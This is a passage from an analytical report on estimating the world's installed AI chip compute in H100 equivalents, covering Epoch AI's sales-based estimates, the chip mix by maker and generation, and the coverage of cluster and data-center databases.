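A dollar spent on the TPU v6e buys three times as much 8-bit compute as a dollar spent on the v5e, so the total depends heavily on when production switched. In January 2026, after advice from experts, Epoch AI began assuming faster switches between models and slightly lower margins. This raised its estimate of TPU units by only 5% but its estimate of TPU compute by 36%. The evidence for the switch dates is mostly conversations with specialists, which outsiders can't check.

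Google's share of Broadcom's revenue is also uncertain. For 2024, Epoch AI treats Google and Meta as the two main buyers of Broadcom's custom chips. It subtracts the $987 million that Meta reported spending with Broadcom, leaving $7–7.5 billion for Google. Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom's Growth into 2026 and Beyond* lists a third existing customer, believed to be ByteDance. If ByteDance had spent $1 billion in 2024, the estimate for Google would be about 16% too high.

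This will get harder as Broadcom gains customers. According to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Broadcom had already delivered chips to OpenAI, with production due in late 2026, and expected to start shipping to two other customers around the same time.

For now, the estimate of TPU shipments is still consistent with Broadcom's reported revenue. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e. At $12,000 each, the chips would cost $9.6 billion. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports AI revenue of $16.7 billion for Broadcom's third quarter. If custom chips still made up 65% of that, they brought in $10.9 billion, which leaves about $1.3 billion from other customers. This only tests consistency, because the TPU estimate also starts from Broadcom's revenue.

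### Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon

Amazon rents out its Trainium chips rather than selling them, so the number of chips can't be calculated from sales revenue. Epoch AI started with its estimate that the New Carlisle and Canton data centers held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. To scale this up to a total, it had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at the two sites (70–85%) and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used (60–90%).

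In early January 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips and noted in its table that it was relatively confident the total was above 2 million. A month later, Amazon disclosed that it had "landed" over 1.4 million. "Landed" could mean delivered or operational, but either way the first estimate was too high, at about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure in March.

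If the site estimates are right, Amazon's figure also implies that the two sites held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips, while the midpoints of the two guessed ranges imply only 58%. In that case, the guesses put the sites' share too low, and the site estimates gave a useful minimum for the number of chips but a poor estimate of the total.

For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' counts. The analysts mostly agree on 400,000 to 450,000 of the older Ascend 910B chip in 2024, although the *Financial Times* reported only 200,000. They disagree much more about 2025, particularly about how many of that year's chips were the newer 910C, which has more than twice the performance. SemiAnalysis projected mostly 910Cs, while the research firm Bernstein expected equal numbers of the two chips. The last column shows all three estimates converted at Epoch AI's rates.

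| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 552,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 386,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis's estimate because it is more detailed, and gives a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. That interval is too narrow because it excludes Bernstein's estimate. The US Commerce Department's figure is even lower, at 200,000 Ascend chips of all types, though it may cover only chips made entirely in China.

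Cambricon is the best documented of the three. Its annual report gives 117,436 chips sold in 2025, a total that includes small, cheap chips for devices outside data centers. Epoch AI removes these in three steps:

1. Cambricon's reported growth rates imply that it sold 38,943 chips in 2024 and produced 25,042. Other analysts estimate that it shipped 25,000 to 26,000 of its AI chip, the Siyuan 590, that year, so Epoch AI treats the remaining 13,901 as small chips.
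2. The small chips earned 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan each.
3. They earned 3.39 million yuan in 2025. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips, which leaves 110,232 of the Siyuan 590.

The method's weak point is step 1, which subtracts chips produced from chips sold. Cambricon produced about 10,000 more chips than it sold in 2025, so the two numbers can differ considerably. But at 0.26 H100e per chip, its 2025 sales total only about 29,000 H100e, too little to affect the world total.

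### The world total

The January 2026 total of over 15 million H100e, now out of date, did not cover all of 2025 because the available NVIDIA accounts ended on 26 October and Broadcom's on 2 November. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave about 16 million H100e sold by the end of September 2025 and about 20 million by the end of the year. Most of the increase from 15 to 20 million therefore reflects sales missing from the January figure, rather than growth between January and May.

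Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If that year ran to the end of September, sellers had delivered about 42 million H100e by then (16 million × 2.6). Adding up the quarters gives the same total. Sellers added about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and if quarterly additions grew at a rate of 2.5 times a year, four quarters added about 26 million to the earlier 16 million. Both calculations use the same database, so their agreement shows only that its figures are consistent. The total also includes chips that were sold but not yet running.

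The uncertainty is large. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for individual batches of chips, and most run from about two-thirds of the median to 1.5 times the median. Applying that spread to the total gives **28 to 63 million H100e**. This is a rough outer range rather than a calculated 90% interval, because errors for different sellers partly cancel and NVIDIA's intervals are narrower. For Hopper and Blackwell together, the low ends add up to 15% less than the median and the high ends to about 17% more. But the misses on Blackwell and Trainium2 are good reasons not to trust a narrow range.

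The total also leaves out some designers. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips. Most of them are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's performance. Microsoft, Intel and startups such as Cerebras and Groq also make AI chips. Epoch AI thinks all these chips together account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute, but describes its research on them as limited and mostly shallow.

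### How fast additions are growing

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 and a doubling time of seven months.

Most of the difference comes from the starting date. The earlier analysis fitted a single trend from 2022 onwards, so it included the surge of 2023, when the H100 arrived in large numbers. Quarterly additions rose from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, a factor of 5.9. The newer rate begins after that surge. From the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, quarterly additions rose from about 0.92 million to 4.5 million H100e, growing by a factor of 2.5 per year.

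Missing data probably inflated the earlier rate too. The database has no figures for Amazon, AMD or Huawei before 2024, so their chips appear all at once in the first quarter of that year. Epoch AI considered the effect minimal because these companies made up less than 10% of production at the time. But in its own table, they account for 25% of the H100e sold in that quarter. If they had the same share in earlier years, the fitted rate would fall from 3.3 to about 2.9.

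The earlier page also describes 3.3 as the growth of total computing capacity, although the trend uses quarterly sales, which can grow at a different rate. In 2025, total capacity roughly tripled while newly installed compute grew 2.7 times, according to Epoch AI.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found the evidence was not statistically significant. Any slowdown could also be a pause between chip generations. NVIDIA had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter, so the data did not yet include them.

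### Looking for an independent count

There seems to be no public world total independent of Epoch AI's. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives additions for the last quarter of 2025, including 2.96 million H100e for NVIDIA and 976,000 for Google, but the data is almost certainly Epoch AI's. It uses Epoch AI's definition of the H100e, and its figure of 132,000 for Huawei matches Epoch AI's table after rounding. *The New York Times* relied on estimates from groups including Epoch AI, Cleanview and SemiAnalysis, according to *Weekly*, a newsletter about the chip industry.

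SemiAnalysis sells a model of AI chip production that draws on supply-chain orders. The firm says it told clients in September 2025 that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs, a month before Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal. If the model were public, it would be the most useful comparison for Epoch AI's estimates, though not a fully independent one, because Epoch takes several of its prices and its Huawei mix from SemiAnalysis.

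Outside counts exist for single sellers. In February 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley used factory capacity to forecast that the manufacturer TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI's current estimate for 2025, based on Amazon's later disclosure, is also about 1.1 million. Epoch AI's first estimate, made almost a year after the forecast, was much further from that figure.

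The comparison for TPUs is less reassuring. Rallies' *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* reports a forecast by unnamed analysts of about 4.3 million TPUs in 2026. Epoch AI's figures imply about 485,000 in the second quarter and 800,000 in the third. If shipments grew by 30% in the fourth quarter, in line with Broadcom's revenue forecast, they would reach about 1.04 million that quarter. To match the analysts' forecast, Google would have had to receive nearly 2 million in the first quarter, which is implausible when shipments were rising so quickly. Either the forecast was far too high, or the analysts were counting something else, such as dies or chips at an earlier stage of production.

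## Which chip models are entering service

Three NVIDIA chips have in turn been the most common AI chip in the list of clusters. According to Pilz and colleagues, the V100 made up over 90% of recorded performance between 2019 and 2021. The A100 began to spread in 2021 and was the most common chip by 2023, when AMD's MI250X and Google's TPU v4 had smaller shares. The H100 followed in 2023 and made up more than half of the total by July 2024.

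NVIDIA released the chips in that order, so the sequence is clear, but the percentages are less certain. Pilz and colleagues chose not to analyze shares by chip type in any detail because the list covers some chips much better than others. NVIDIA's accounts can partly correct for this uneven coverage.

### NVIDIA's installed chips at the end of 2024

In February 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much computing power NVIDIA's data center chips had worldwide, and how much of it came from each generation. NVIDIA's financial reports gave the total amount of money that customers had spent. The list of clusters gave the relative quantity of each model. The analysis had six steps:

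1. Count the chips of each model that entered operation in the recorded clusters, and remove them again if the owner replaced the cluster.
2. Multiply each count by the chip's price, which Epoch AI assumed to fall by 30% a year after release.
3. Take 80% of NVIDIA's data center revenue as revenue from chips, and shift it three months later to allow for installation.
4. Divide this revenue by the recorded spending for each quarter, and multiply the number of every model by the result. The list contained about a fifth of the spending, so the multiplier was typically about five.
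5. Multiply the number of chips by their dense 16-bit performance, and add up the quarters.
6. Subtract chips that have probably failed, assuming an average life of five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

The fourth step assumes that the missing clusters contain the same mix of models as the recorded ones. Suppose the list for one quarter has 10,000 new H100s at $30,000 each and 5,000 new A100s at $8,000 each, worth $340 million in total. If NVIDIA's chip revenue that quarter was $1.7 billion, the multiplier is five, and the estimate is 50,000 H100s and 25,000 A100s.

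If the list had missed more A100s than H100s, and customers had really bought equal numbers, the same revenue would pay for about 44,700 of each. There would be 79% more A100s than estimated, but total computing power would be less than 2% higher. In this example, total computing power can be estimated quite well from revenue, but the mix of chips is much less certain.

Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2024 was 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 16 bits, or about 4 million H100e. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, made up 77% of that total. The table gives each generation's share at the end of each year. The V100 belongs to the Volta generation and the A100 to the Ampere generation.

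| End of year | Volta | Ampere | Hopper | Total (16-bit FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 96% | – | – | 0.05 × 10²¹ |
| 2020 | 74% | 24% | – | 0.14 × 10²¹ |
| 2021 | 33% | 66% | – | 0.33 × 10²¹ |
| 2022 | 12% | 87% | – | 0.85 × 10²¹ |
| 2023 | 6% | 62% | 33% | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% | 3.9 × 10²¹ |

Total compute has grown by a fitted factor of 2.3 a year since 2019 (90% confidence interval 2.2 to 2.5), though growth varied from about 1.7 times in 2023 to 2.7 times in 2024. The interval for the total is 3.6 to 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which reflects only uncertainty about which clusters were recorded. The total also depends on how fast prices are assumed to fall, and rates between 10% and 40% a year give totals from 3 to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

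Epoch AI's later sales data support the 77% estimate of Hopper's share. They start from the same NVIDIA revenue as the February 2025 analysis but use different evidence, the company's comments to investors, to divide it among models. By the end of September 2024, NVIDIA had sold about 3.1 million H100e of Hopper chips, including the versions for China. Assuming a three-month delay, these would have been running by the end of the year, compared with 3.0 million in the February 2025 analysis. Combining the sales data for chips sold since 2022 with the earlier analysis for older chips puts Hopper's share at about 81%.

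The assumption about missing clusters caused little error because NVIDIA's generations mostly follow one another. The method scales each quarter separately, so if nearly all the chips sold in a quarter are H100s, the number of H100 clusters missing from the list doesn't affect the estimated mix. The assumption is more likely to cause errors when customers buy two generations at once, or when NVIDIA sells a separate model in a country that the list covers poorly.

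The analysis left out Google's TPUs but said they might provide about as much computing power as NVIDIA's chips. That now looks like an overestimate, because the later sales table has 0.94 million H100e of TPUs up to the end of 2024, compared with 4.7 million for NVIDIA. The TPU figures start in late 2022, but older TPUs are very unlikely to make up a fivefold difference.

### From Hopper to Blackwell

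The February 2025 analysis contained no Blackwell chips, because none had yet appeared in the list of clusters. Sales were already changing quickly. Epoch AI's notes on NVIDIA's accounts give the following sequence:

- **Quarter to January 2025:** Blackwell brought in about a third of data center revenue.
- **Quarter to April 2025:** Blackwell reached nearly 70% of compute revenue, and NVIDIA called the transition "nearly complete".
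- **Quarter to July 2025:** Sales of the H100 and H200 rose again. The B300, also called Blackwell Ultra, had "tens of billions" of dollars in sales, which Epoch AI takes to be perhaps half of Blackwell.
- **Quarter to October 2025:** The B300 reached two-thirds of Blackwell.

By January 2026, the B300 accounted for the majority of NVIDIA's AI revenue and the H100 for less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Revenue shares differ from shares of chips or computing power because newer chips cost more and are usually faster.

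A hypothetical quarter has $10 billion of revenue, divided to fit those statements. The prices are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges: $43,200 for a B300, $37,200 for a B200 and $25,600 for an H100 or H200.

| Chip | Revenue | Share of revenue | GPUs | Share of GPUs | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $6 billion | 60% | 139,000 | 54% | 351,000 | 59% |
| B200 | $3 billion | 30% | 81,000 | 31% | 204,000 | 34% |
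| H100 and H200 | $1 billion | 10% | 39,000 | 15% | 39,000 | 7% |

Hopper therefore accounts for 10% of the revenue, 15% of the chips and 7% of the computing power. The B300's share of computing power is slightly smaller than its share of revenue, because it costs more than the B200 but performs 8-bit operations at the same rate.

The mix of chips entering service changes well before the mix of installed chips. In the first quarter of 2023, Hopper chips made up about 70% of the 8-bit performance that NVIDIA sold. They didn't become the largest part of its installed base until about a year later, according to the February 2025 analysis. Recent sales are therefore the better guide to what a new building contains, while the installed base is the better guide to what AI developers have available overall.

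Blackwell took over the installed base faster than earlier generations did. In the February 2025 analysis, Epoch AI observed that a generation tends to fall below half of NVIDIA's installed total about four years after its introduction. Volta and Ampere fit this pattern, falling below half in the third quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2024, respectively. But Hopper fell below half after only about three years. By NVIDIA's own count through October 2025, which excludes China, Hopper accounted for 4 million H100e and Blackwell for 7.6 million, leaving Hopper with 34% of their combined total.

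According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA had started to ship its next generation, Rubin, by October 2026, but the sales data did not yet include it. If installation takes about three months, large numbers of Rubin GPUs could not be running much before the end of 2026. Rubin will then affect the mix by performance long before it makes up most of the chips. In a hypothetical shipment of 90 Blackwell GPUs and 10 Rubin GPUs, the Rubin GPUs would provide 28% of the 8-bit performance.

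### Chips from other companies

NVIDIA had sold about half of all AI chips by the end of 2025, but those chips had over 66% of the total computing power, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Other designers' chips were therefore about half as powerful on average. The overview describes this capacity as "in use", but the underlying data count deliveries. The sales data were last updated on 24 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the shares in the overview are about a year older than the newest data.

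In January 2026, Epoch AI put NVIDIA's share of computing power at "over 60%". Part of the increase since then comes from a correction in March, when Epoch AI adopted Amazon's lower count of Trainium2 chips and removed about 0.7 million H100e from the other designers' total. With a world total of 15 million H100e, that alone would raise NVIDIA's share from 60% to 63%.

Uncertainty about the number of old, weak chips also affects shares by number more than shares by computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received between 200,000 and 1 million of its older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024. The difference of 800,000 is 4% of the roughly 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but at 0.19 H100e each, those 800,000 chips would add less than 1% to the world's AI computing power.

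Huawei's share is also smaller by performance than by chip count. According to Epoch AI's overview, Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025. This is probably its share of all chips sold through 2025, since Epoch AI's estimates of 450,000 Huawei chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025 add up to about 6% of the 20 million total. Those Huawei chips provide about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of total performance.

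The H20 made up about 25% of the GPUs that NVIDIA sold in 2024 but only 4% of their 8-bit performance. AMD is an exception among NVIDIA's competitors because its MI300X counts as 1.32 H100e. In the third quarter of 2024, AMD therefore sold almost as much computing power as Google received in TPUs, with only a quarter as many chips.

Google's TPUs have since changed more than any of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power of those shipments doubled. This implies that the average TPU shipped was about 20% more powerful.

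| Quarter | TPUs | H100e | H100e per TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 559,000 | 183,000 | 0.33 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 485,000 | about 1 million | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 800,000 | about 2 million | 2.5 |

Over the two years, the number of TPUs shipped per quarter rose by 43%, while their computing power rose 11-fold. An analyst who counted only chips would miss nearly all of this growth.

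Suppose NVIDIA sold 1.5 million Blackwell GPUs, or about 3.8 million H100e, in each of the second and third quarters of 2026, and TPUs were the only other chips sold. The TPU share of the market would rise from 24% to 35% by number of chips, and from 21% to 35% by performance. The two shares are equal in the third quarter because the average TPU had become about as powerful as a Blackwell GPU.

The average rose because the mix of models changed. In 2024, most TPUs were still the small v5e. The v6e replaced it from late 2024, and the v7, which Google calls Ironwood, followed in 2025. An average of 2.5 would require some chips more powerful than the v7, which is equivalent to 2.33 H100e. One candidate is the TPU 8i, which Broadcom began shipping in production in its fiscal third quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, compared the chip's performance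 to Rubin's. But the figures are rounded, and 858,000 TPU v7s would also provide 2 million H100e.

If quarterly additions worldwide have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year from the 4.5 million H100e of late 2025, they were about 9 million in the third quarter of 2026. Google's 2 million would then be roughly 22% of the total, the same share as in the last quarter of 2025. The share for the second quarter of 2026 comes out at only 14%, so a single quarter can't reliably show whether Google is gaining or losing ground.

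These shares leave out some new models because Epoch AI's sales data don't cover chips designed by OpenAI or Meta. CRN reports that Broadcom has started to ship OpenAI's first chip, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Tan said shipments of both companies' chips were increasing. As these chips become more common, the data will increasingly overstate NVIDIA's share.

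Epoch AI considers the H100e conversion between different designers' chips most accurate for training models, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, so shares in H100e are less meaningful for other kinds of work.

### How uneven reporting distorts the mix

Epoch AI's *Coverage* estimates what share of each type of chip the list of clusters contained in early 2025:

- NVIDIA H100: 20–37%
- AMD MI300X: 18%
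- NVIDIA A100: 12%
- Google TPUs: less than 4%
- NVIDIA chips designed for China (A800, H800 and H20): about 2%
- Custom chips from Amazon, Microsoft and Meta: very few

An H100 was at least five times as likely as a TPU to be on Pilz and colleagues' list of AI clusters. They explain that Google mostly uses TPUs internally and says little about where it installs them. The list also overrepresents new chips. Performance per chip in the leading clusters grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, compared with 1.38 for AI chips in general at 16 bits. The paper attributes the difference to leading clusters using leading chips.

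If the coverage of each type is known, the natural correction is to divide:

estimated amount = recorded amount ÷ coverage

The recorded amounts below are invented, but the coverage figures are Epoch AI's. The ranges come from using 37% and then 20% as the coverage figure for the H100.

| Chip | Recorded (H100e) | Recorded share | Coverage | Corrected (H100e) | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
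| H100 | 800,000 | 80% | 20–37% | 2.2–4.0 million | 45–60% |
| A100 | 90,000 | 9% | 12% | 750,000 | 11–16% |
| MI300X | 54,000 | 5% | 18% | 300,000 | 5–6% |
| TPU | 48,000 | 5% | 4% | 1.2 million | 18–25% |
| NVIDIA chips for China | 8,000 | 1% | 2% | 400,000 | 6–8% |

Correcting for coverage lowers the H100's share of the total from 80% to about half and raises the TPU's from 5% to around a fifth. The TPU's share may be even higher, because the correction assumes 4% coverage for TPUs, which is the upper limit. At 2% coverage, TPUs would make up 31–40% of the corrected total.

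The correction rests on several assumptions:

- The coverage figures are accurate, and they refer to the same date and the same kinds of cluster as the recorded amounts. Small percentages matter most here, since an error of two percentage points barely affects the H100 but can double the TPU figure.
- The recorded amounts contain no duplicates or misidentified chips. At 4% coverage, a TPU cluster of 10,000 H100e that appeared on the list twice would add 250,000 H100e to the corrected total.
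- The list contains at least some chips of every type. If it has no Microsoft chips, the recorded amount is zero, and dividing zero by any coverage still gives zero.
- Coverage stays the same when the list changes. If analysts find another large TPU cluster, they have to recalculate the coverage before they divide by it, or they will count their own discovery as growth.

A more basic problem is that nobody can calculate coverage from the list alone. Pilz and colleagues estimated it by comparing recorded performance with public figures for chip production and sales, so dividing recorded performance by that coverage only recovers those figures. The calculation shows which way the list is distorted and by how much, but sales data are a better starting point for estimating the actual mix of chips.

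A count from outside Epoch AI shows a similar distortion. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists 460,904 Hopper GPUs in the clusters it tracks, compared with 41,208 A100s, a ratio of 11 to 1. NVIDIA counts 4 million Hopper GPUs, so the index covers about 12% of them. Epoch AI's sales table lists about 900,000 A100s from 2022 to 2023 alone, so the index covers less than 5% of A100s. The ratio in the index is more than twice the ratio in the sales figures, though some of the difference could be due to owners retiring old A100 clusters.

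The index also calls Hopper "the installed base". That fits the clusters it tracks, but according to NVIDIA's own count, Blackwell already had almost twice Hopper's total computing power by October 2025.

### Chips inferred from a site's owner and date

Epoch AI's database of data centers lists chip types for many sites. Where the company has disclosed nothing, Epoch AI usually infers the chips from its own data on sales and owners, and these inferred entries are not a separate source for the chip mix.

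If the sales data indicated that 60% of the TPUs Google received in one quarter were v7s, Epoch AI would assign roughly that mix to each Google building that opened in the next quarter. Adding up ten such buildings would give about 60% again, whatever chips they actually contained, so the match could not confirm the sales data.

Errors carry over to building estimates in the same way. Epoch AI's January 2026 revision of its TPU model raised the average computing power of a TPU by 29%. A revision like that would alter the estimate for every Google building whose chips Epoch AI had inferred, even with no change at the sites.

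A facility can provide new evidence about which chip models are entering service if someone discloses its chips, or if analysts know both its power and its chip count. At Abilene, the 2.04 kW of IT power per GPU would point to Blackwell rather than the H100 even if nobody had named the chip.

An analyst who wants an independent check on the mix of chip models should therefore use only the chip records that come from company disclosures. The result would still overrepresent companies that tend to announce their purchases, as the list of clusters did.

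## From partial coverage to a world total

Dividing by coverage can correct the recorded amount of each chip type, and the same division can turn all the recorded compute into a world total:

world total = recorded compute ÷ coverage

But coverage is itself a fraction of the world total:

coverage = recorded compute ÷ world total

Calculating coverage requires a separate estimate of the world total, which Epoch AI bases on its chip sales data. For 31 March 2026, Epoch AI compared the 5.2 million H100e at sites in its data center database with the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025, which gives a coverage of 26%.

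Dividing the 5.2 million in the site records by 26% coverage gives 20 million, the amount sold, because coverage is the recorded amount divided by the amount sold. The result would be the same even if the site records were badly wrong. If the analysts had recorded only 2.6 million, coverage would be 13%, and 2.6 million divided by 13% is also 20 million. A world total calculated this way repeats the sales-based total and therefore cannot confirm it.

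The records provide a minimum, since the world must have at least as much compute as the analysts have found. A minimum of 5.2 million is a weak test of a sales total of 20 million. The test becomes stronger as coverage rises, and coverage above 100% would prove that either the sales total was too low or the site estimates were too high.

### The 10–20% for the cluster list

Pilz and colleagues published their list before Epoch AI had a sales database, so they compared it with four kinds of public information:

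- Press reports and analysts' estimates suggest that manufacturers made 9.6 to 13.1 million AI chips by the end of 2024. The list has 1.2 million, or 9–12.5%.
- Eight large companies had 2.09 to 2.47 million chips between them, according to public reports. The list has 340,000 of these, or 14–16%.
- The market research firm IDC estimated China's total 16-bit performance at the end of each year from 2020 to 2024. The list has 10–20% of it, depending on the year.
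- For about half of the 25 largest known training runs, the list has a cluster that the developer used or could plausibly have used.

The overall estimate of 10–20% roughly spans the first three results. The paper describes its production-based figure of about 10% as a share of performance, but the comparison counts chips, so a small TPU counts the same as an H100. Converting each type to H100e, counting an average TPU as 0.3, gives about 1.0 million recorded out of a total of 5.0 to 7.4 million, or 14–21%, so the list covers a somewhat larger share of computing power than of chips.

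Coverage varies much more by company. The figures below leave out Google's TPUs, and those for Amazon, Google and Tencent include only chips from 2024.

| Company | Chips in public reports | Chips on the list | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| CoreWeave | 175,000 | 57,000 | 33% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
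| Tencent | 230,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Amazon | 200,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |

The paper gives 22.8% for CoreWeave, which is 57,000 divided by the 250,000 GPUs of all types that the company reportedly had. For Amazon, Epoch AI gives 10% instead of 0%. The difference probably comes from a cluster of 20,000 H100s (10% of 200,000) that Amazon announced in 2023. Pilz and colleagues left it out because Amazon didn't specify whether the chips were on one campus.

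The public figures are rough. The estimate for Microsoft assumes that the company bought 19% of all H100s because it provided about 19% of NVIDIA's revenue in 2023. Its range is 19% of the estimated total H100 production of 2.5 to 4.5 million. The estimate for Apple is the reported number of servers, about 22,500, multiplied by eight GPUs per server.

Average coverage does not give a reliable estimate for a single company. Dividing Meta's count of 149,000 chips by the eight-company average of 15% gives 993,000, nearly three times the number Meta reported. Apple's count is zero, so its estimate would also be zero.

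Rising coverage can also look like growth. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, recorded performance in China rose by a factor of 3.5, while IDC's total rose by a factor of 1.7. Coverage doubled from 10% to 20%, so about half of the apparent growth came from finding a larger share of the clusters. IDC's total includes some chips outside the paper's definition of an AI supercomputer, so true coverage was probably a little higher in every year.

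The list includes the clusters for about half of the training runs, far above its estimated overall coverage of 10–20%, which suggests that it covers large clusters better than small ones. But for two-thirds of the 25 models, Pilz and colleagues found no official confirmation that the developer had used the cluster. They also point out that owners who publicize their largest cluster have no reason to publish the number and size of their smaller ones.

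### The 46% for the data center database

Epoch AI has published several coverage estimates for its data center database, all of them relative to chip sales:

| Date | Coverage | Sites in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | 26% | – |
| 16 September 2026 | 44% | 86 |
| 3 December 2026 | 46% (90% interval 30–79%) | about 99 |

Readers can roughly reproduce the March figure. Adding up the latest entries for each site in the table that Epoch AI published in June gives 4.9 million H100e at 31 sites. Including an expansion of Colossus 2, dated 6 April in the table, would bring the sum to 5.2 million, the figure Epoch AI used. The table also has an entry named "TEST for cooling quantities" that repeats the values for Google's Omaha site, so including it would count Omaha twice.

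The March estimate depends on the assumption that chips start running three months after they are sold. If they started running immediately, coverage would be measured against chips sold by the end of March 2026. Those would total about 26 million H100e if sales kept growing at their recent rate, and coverage would be 20%. With a six-month delay, the total would be about 16 million H100e and coverage would be 33%.

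For December, Epoch AI gives the percentage but no recorded total in H100e. Its newest overview has enough data to estimate one. The five sites with the most compute have 4.85 million H100e on 4,419 MW of IT power, or about 1,100 H100e per MW. At that ratio, the 15.7 GW at all 99 sites would correspond to 17.2 million H100e. This is 41% of the roughly 42 million H100e that sellers had delivered by the end of September, reasonably close to Epoch AI's estimate of 46%.

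The table shows what the same 17.2 million implies across Epoch AI's interval.

| Coverage | World total (H100e) | Missing from the database (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 57 million | 40 million |
| 46% | 37 million | 20 million |
| 79% | 22 million | 5 million |

The undiscovered sites would have about a quarter as much compute as the known ones if coverage were 79%, and more than twice as much if it were 30%. The missing amount therefore varies by a factor of almost nine, while the highest world total is 2.6 times the lowest.

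The sum and the coverage also have to come from the same date. Dividing December's 17.2 million H100e by March's 26% coverage would give 66 million H100e. Recorded compute more than tripled between the two dates, but much of that increase came from Epoch AI adding existing sites to its records.

### Which compute is missing

Epoch AI's database is far from a random sample of the world's data centers, because Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and finds some kinds of building more easily than others. The database may therefore have the wrong mix of countries, owners and chips, which a random sample of 46% of the world's data centers would get about right.

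**Small sites** could account for much of the gap. At 1,100 H100e per MW, a 50 MW site has 55,000 H100e, so about 370 such sites would make up the missing 20 million. If they all used H100s, at about 690 H100e per MW, it would take about 580. SemiAnalysis tracks about 5,000 data center facilities of all kinds, so several hundred unreported sites of this size seem plausible, although that many the size of Abilene would be impossible.

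**Older sites** are missing because the database mostly starts with buildings that opened in 2024. The chips already running by then can't explain much of the gap. Epoch AI estimated that NVIDIA's installed chips totaled about 1.4 million H100e at the end of 2023, or 3% of the 42 million sold by September 2026. Even if other companies' chips doubled that figure, it would still be small. Older buildings matter more if their owners have since filled them with new chips, because the sales data would include those chips and the site records would not.

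**Sites abroad** are harder to document, and Epoch AI's lower size threshold for them only partly makes up for its focus on American sites.

**Buildings without visible cooling**, such as Amazon's standard data centers, lack one of the three features that analysts look for in satellite images. If another company uses a similar design, analysts may mistake its data center for a warehouse.

These gaps distort any share calculated from the database. Suppose it covered 60% of American compute and 20% of compute elsewhere, and that the true amounts were 25 million and 10 million H100e. The database would then contain 15 million and 2 million, and the American share would appear to be 88% instead of 71%. Dividing both recorded amounts by the overall coverage of 49% would give the correct world total of 35 million but leave the American share at 88%.

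Coverage of compute also differs from coverage of power. Dividing 15.7 GW of IT power by the 46% compute coverage gives 34 GW for the world. But if the missing 20 million H100e were all H100s, they would need 29 GW, and the world total would be 45 GW.

### How errors combine

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which corresponds to a standard error of about 27% for one site. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel when the estimates are added, so the percentage error of the sum shrinks with the square root of the number of sites. For 100 sites of similar size, the standard error of the sum is 27% ÷ 10, or 2.7%.

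The real sites differ greatly in size. The five largest have 28% of the recorded IT power, so an error at one of them affects the sum more than an error at a smaller site. Even if the other 94 were all the same size, the standard error would be about 4%.

The recorded sum also has a small bias. If a 100 MW estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the true value could be 140 MW or 71 MW, which is 40 MW more or 29 MW less. If Epoch AI's estimates are at the middle of such ranges, the true sum will be 3–4% higher on average.

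Errors that affect every site in the same direction don't cancel when the sites are added together, so covering more sites doesn't reduce them. For chips from Google, Amazon and other companies, Epoch AI assumes that each watt of chip power requires 1.74 watts of IT power. If the true figure were 1.5, a given amount of IT power would support 16% more of these chips at every site where Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from power.

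With both kinds of error, the standard error of the sum is

√(site error² ÷ number of sites + shared error²)

The table assumes a site error of 27% and a shared error of 15%.

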